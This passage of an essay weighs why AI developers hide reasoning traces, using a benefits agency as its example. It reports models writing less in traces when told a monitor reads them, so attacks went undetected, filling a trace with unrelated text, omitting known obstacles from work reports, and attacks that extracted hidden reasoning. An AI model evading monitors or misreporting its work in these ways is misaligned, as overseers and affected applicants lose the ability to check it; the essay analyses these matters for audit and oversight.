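The agency might do better to run each file twice, with and without the psychiatric report. If the advice is the same, the caseworker receives the memo from the run without the report and can be sure that the report did not affect what he reads. If the advice differs, the case goes to the cleared reviewer. Suppose 300 of the month's 1,000 files contain a report and each report takes ten minutes to read, so that reviewing them all would take 50 hours. If the advice changes in only 40, the work falls to under seven hours, and the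 reviewer also sees the cases in which the report would have helped the applicant.

The agency would have to try this on closed files first. Language models can give different answers to the same file, so it should repeat each run before attributing a change to the report. It would also have to remove every saved summary and score that drew on the report, because a run meant to exclude the diagnosis could still include it through last year's memo.

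## Why do model developers withhold the full reasoning trace?

If the benefits agency builds its support system on a commercial language model, the developer decides who may read the reasoning trace, even though the agency decides which of its staff may read the psychiatric report. The largest developers withhold the full trace, so the agency's caseworker and auditor get a summary at most.

### What customers receive

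Developers change their terms often, so the table gives the date on which each piece of documentation applied.

| Models | Date | Text the customer can read | Encrypted copy of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's newer Claude models | 25 November 2026 | None by default, a summary on request | Yes |
| OpenAI's hosted models | 4 June 2026 | None by default, a summary on request | On request |
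| gpt-oss, which anyone can download | 30 April 2026 | The full trace | Not needed |

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, no setting returns the raw trace, and the summary is written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes similar terms and adds that a customer may have to verify its organisation before it can get summaries. The customer's software receives an encrypted copy of the trace, which it can't read but sends back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that Google's service also used encrypted reasoning, and describes how researchers recovered traces from all three companies in early July 2026. Those attacks stopped working after the companies acknowledged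 the researchers' report.

OpenAI treats its downloadable models differently. Its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how a company that runs gpt-oss can pass the full trace to its own customers.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Outsiders could therefore have repeated Anthropic's hint test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's full traces, but with current Claude models they can test only the summaries and the answers.

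An agency can't easily get around this by asking the model to include its trace in the memo, because on several recent models Anthropic may refuse requests that try to draw out internal reasoning in the answer. Customers still pay for the hidden reasoning, which made up 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens billed in one OpenAI example. The agency can therefore log a trace's length but not its contents.

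### Keeping the trace free of pressure

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the reasoning trace and explained why. It wanted to monitor the raw trace for misbehaviour, such as attempts to manipulate the user, and believed this would work only if it did not train the model to make the trace look acceptable. It also did not want to show users text that it had not trained the model to keep within OpenAI's rules, and it mentioned competitive advantage as another reason.

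In the argument about monitoring, secrecy is a safety measure. If customers could read the traces, some would complain about rude or alarming passages, and the developer would be tempted to train those passages away. That training might change only what the model writes, not how it reasons. But a developer could publish traces and still refuse to train on them, if it could tolerate the complaints.

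Some evidence suggests that models write differently when they are told they have an audience. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told Astra to break into a decoy storage system while a second model, the monitor, saw only its trace. The monitor caught every successful attack when the prompt did not mention monitoring, but substantially fewer when the prompt included a notice that a monitor was reading the trace. The notice did not ask Astra to hide anything, but Astra wrote much less, and some successful attacks had no trace at all. A similar notice made little difference in a test where Astra had to give wrong answers on purpose, so the effect isn't universal.

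This supports OpenAI's worry only in part. Hiding the traces from customers doesn't remove their audience, because OpenAI runs its own monitors over them. Two years of hiding the traces also hasn't kept them informative. In traces of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to write them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Nobody knows whether these figures would be worse if customers had been able to read the traces. The argument gives developers a good reason not to train on the trace, but a weaker reason to hide it.

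### Showing text that nobody has checked

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives "safety" as the reason for showing only summaries, without elaborating. A raw trace can contain things the final answer rightly leaves out. While considering the benefits application, a model might write "perhaps she is lying about her address" and drop the idea two lines later. A caseworker who read that line might find it hard to forget, and an applicant who obtained the trace would be justifiably upset.

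Raw traces can also be hard to read. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined some of Astra's raw reasoning before release. According to OpenAI, AISI found the text generally understandable, but more compressed than earlier models' reasoning and with more unclear phrases. AISI also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible in the later turns of a long task.

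Both points are fair reasons not to show caseworkers the trace, especially since full traces did not help people reject wrong answers in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. But they are weak reasons to withhold it from auditors, who expect discarded ideas and can take the time to work out odd phrases.

### Stopping rivals from training on it

Distillation means training one model, the student, on text produced by another, the teacher. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, argues that reasoning traces are especially valuable for this because they can contain information missing from the final answer. OpenAI also presents distillation as a safety problem, because the student may acquire the teacher's hacking skills without its safeguards.

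OpenAI tested how much the trace adds by training copies of one pretrained student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. Some copies learned from the answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that a customer can normally see. Others also had the exact traces. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish news report, the copies with traces usually did better after the first round of training. After further training, they did better only with the most computing power tested, and did worse with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* also reports that the advantage persisted with more computing power, but does not mention the reversal with less.

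The trace seems to help rivals, though less consistently than the companies' warnings suggest. Rivals evidently want it. OpenAI reported a campaign in July 2026 in which more than 4,000 users tried to extract hidden reasoning. Anthropic has claimed that new safeguards cut the amount of data harvested from its models by 90% to 99%, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The article also notes that no independent party has published the server logs or account records behind the allegations against particular companies.

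Until recently, a determined attacker also had a fair chance of reading reasoning that auditors couldn't get. In OpenAI's internal test, automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

Of the three reasons, competition has the best evidence, although nearly all of it comes from companies with an interest in secrecy. This concern applies mainly to large-scale access. The first campaigns that Anthropic disclosed involved more than 16 million exchanges, according to IBTimes UK. An auditor might read only 1,000 traces from a benefits agency, and she can sign a contract that forbids training on them. The contract matters because even 1,000 good traces may have some value to a rival.

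### What the trace is worth to an outsider

The best argument for disclosure is OpenAI's finding that monitors do much better when they can read the trace. OpenAI uses this result to justify its own monitoring, but it applies equally to an auditor who has only the memo.

Final reports may also be getting less complete. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. If the benefits system failed to open an attachment and left this out of the memo, the trace might be the only record of the failure.

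Withholding traces also skews the research towards open-weight models. Young's hint tests covered only those models, and outsiders can't run the same tests on the full traces of the models that many organisations buy.

But a trace is less useful when the model writes little in it. Astra produced short or empty traces more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounts for most of the decline in its monitorability. On one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers, though, mentioned the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. A doctor reviewing those cases would have lost little without the trace.

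### A summary can fail where the trace did not

To show how the model reached its answer, a summary has to match the trace and the trace has to match the computation, and either match can fail on its own. Suppose the trace behind the benefits memo contains these notes: "14,000, monthly? Heading unclear. Over limit if monthly. No proof of residence. Refuse." A summariser might turn them into "The applicant's income exceeds the limit and she has not proved her residence, so refusal is appropriate." The summary is easier to read, but it omits the doubt about whether the income figure is monthly, which is what the caseworker most needed to see.

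The opposite failure occurred in OpenAI's tests. Researchers asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else in its trace. Astra filled the trace with sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. An accurate summary of that trace would describe the desk and mug without explaining how Astra reached its answer.

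When both links are imperfect, the losses multiply. Suppose again that the psychiatric report influences 30% of recommendations, and that traces name it in 75% of those cases and never otherwise. If the summary keeps 80% of those mentions, the reader learns of the influence in only 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of the cases where it occurred. When the summary doesn't mention the report, the chance that it played a part is

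0.30 × 0.40 / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70) = 0.15

compared with 0.10 for someone who reads the trace.

The 80% figure is invented, because there seem to be no published measurements for the commercial summarisers. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but customers can't check this because only the developer has both texts. OpenAI's distillation study compares summaries with traces only as training material. Its results suggest that traces contain something useful that summaries lack, but they don't show whether the missing part includes the factors that decided an answer.

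Summaries also differ from traces in tone. OpenAI's documentation includes a summary, for a question about the capital of France, that describes the answer as well known and mentions possibly adding "just a hint of that charm". The raw traces in the Astra system card are clipped notes, such as "We need answer. User imposes weird constraint". These examples come from different models and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive. It would be worrying if summaries regularly turned rough notes into polite prose, because readers may trust the prose more.

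Researchers could measure part of the problem with an open-weight model by taking 200 gpt-oss traces that mention a planted hint, having another model summarise them, and counting how many summaries still mention it. The result would apply only to that summariser, not to Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but it would replace a guess with a measurement.

### When the summary is missing

AISI, an outside evaluator, received summaries of Astra's reasoning through the same kind of interface that customers use, and up to 80% of them were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. OpenAI's system card records AISI's concern that, if summaries were still missing after release, this could undermine the summary-based monitoring that AISI intends to use in its own cyber evaluations.

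AISI did have raw reasoning for its legibility check, but that check covered only single exchanges. AISI had limited time and could not complete tests of how well monitors work when Astra acts over many steps. These gaps matter because traces are likely to be most informative on long tasks. AISI made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

The problem predates Astra. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply apparently from OpenAI staff describes missing summaries for the older models o3 and o3-pro as "known and expected" under some conditions, particularly when the model has access to tools. A benefits system that searches files uses tools, so the agency should check for the same gaps.

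A missing summary is less dangerous than one that leaves something out, as long as the screen shows that the summary is missing. If the software hides the empty box, the caseworker may assume there was nothing to report.

### Access without publication

Governments already have some restricted access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, later found two unknown security flaws in it, and combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. Although this was a security test rather than a study of traces, it shows that outsiders with good access can find what the company missed without the company publishing its secrets. The weakness of voluntary access is that the developer can narrow it.

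A benefits agency's auditor is in a weaker position than a government institute. The developer could let her read a sample of traces on its own computers, under a contract that forbids copying. Or she could submit questions, such as "How many of these 500 traces mention a psychiatric report?", and receive only the counts. She would have to choose the classifier that produces the counts herself and check some of its output by hand, because Young found that the choice of classifier can change the result considerably.

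A third arrangement would use the encrypted copies. The agency could store each copy with the case log, and the developer could decrypt one if an auditor or a court asked for it. This resembles the procedure in the Austrian credit case, where a judge may read the formula that the customer can't. In the documentation described here, no developer offers this, and the copies are provided only for continuing a conversation. The agency would therefore need a contract that keeps them readable for as long as an applicant can appeal. It would also have to guard them carefully, because they might include the contents of the psychiatric report. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI had to close a route by which somebody who already held another user's encrypted reasoning could recover its contents.

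An agency that doesn't want to depend on a developer's consent can run an open-weight model and keep the traces itself. It should first compare that model's error rate on closed files with the commercial model's, since applicants would gain little from an auditable system that wrongly refused more of them.
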